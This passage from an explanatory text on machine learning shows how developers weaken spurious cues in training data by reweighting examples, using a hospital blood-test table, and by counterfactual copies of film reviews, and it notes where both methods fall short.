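which is the frequency that the combination would have if the cue and outcome were unrelated, divided by its actual frequency. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a blood test at 4 am and 30 of them die, while 70 of the other 900 die.

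| Patients | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at 4 am, died | 30 | 0.33 | 10 |
| Test at 4 am, survived | 70 | 1.29 | 90 |
| Other times, died | 70 | 1.29 | 90 |
| Other times, survived | 830 | 0.98 | 810 |

After weighting, 10% of the patients die in both groups, so the hour alone no longer predicts death. The hour may still predict death in combination with another cue, such as a weekend admission. Weighting also makes the 30 patients who died after a 4 am test count as only 10, although their records may contain the best examples of severe illness. The model will probably be less accurate at the same hospital, where the hour remains informative, and its predicted risks may need recalibrating.

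Developers can also break the link between a cue and the outcome by copying training examples and changing only the cue. In the film reviews, they could add a copy of each review with the other actor's name and the same label. This works only if the cue has no effect on the outcome. Changing the recorded time of a blood test from 4 am to 4 pm doesn't change the patient's illness, but changing a drug dose while keeping the same outcome would teach the model that the dose doesn't matter.

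Neither method removes cues that nobody has listed, and a model may still infer a listed cue from related entries. For example, it may infer the hour of a medical test from the name of a night-shift doctor. Developers should therefore evaluate the model again with the cue reversed, and also change the related entries.
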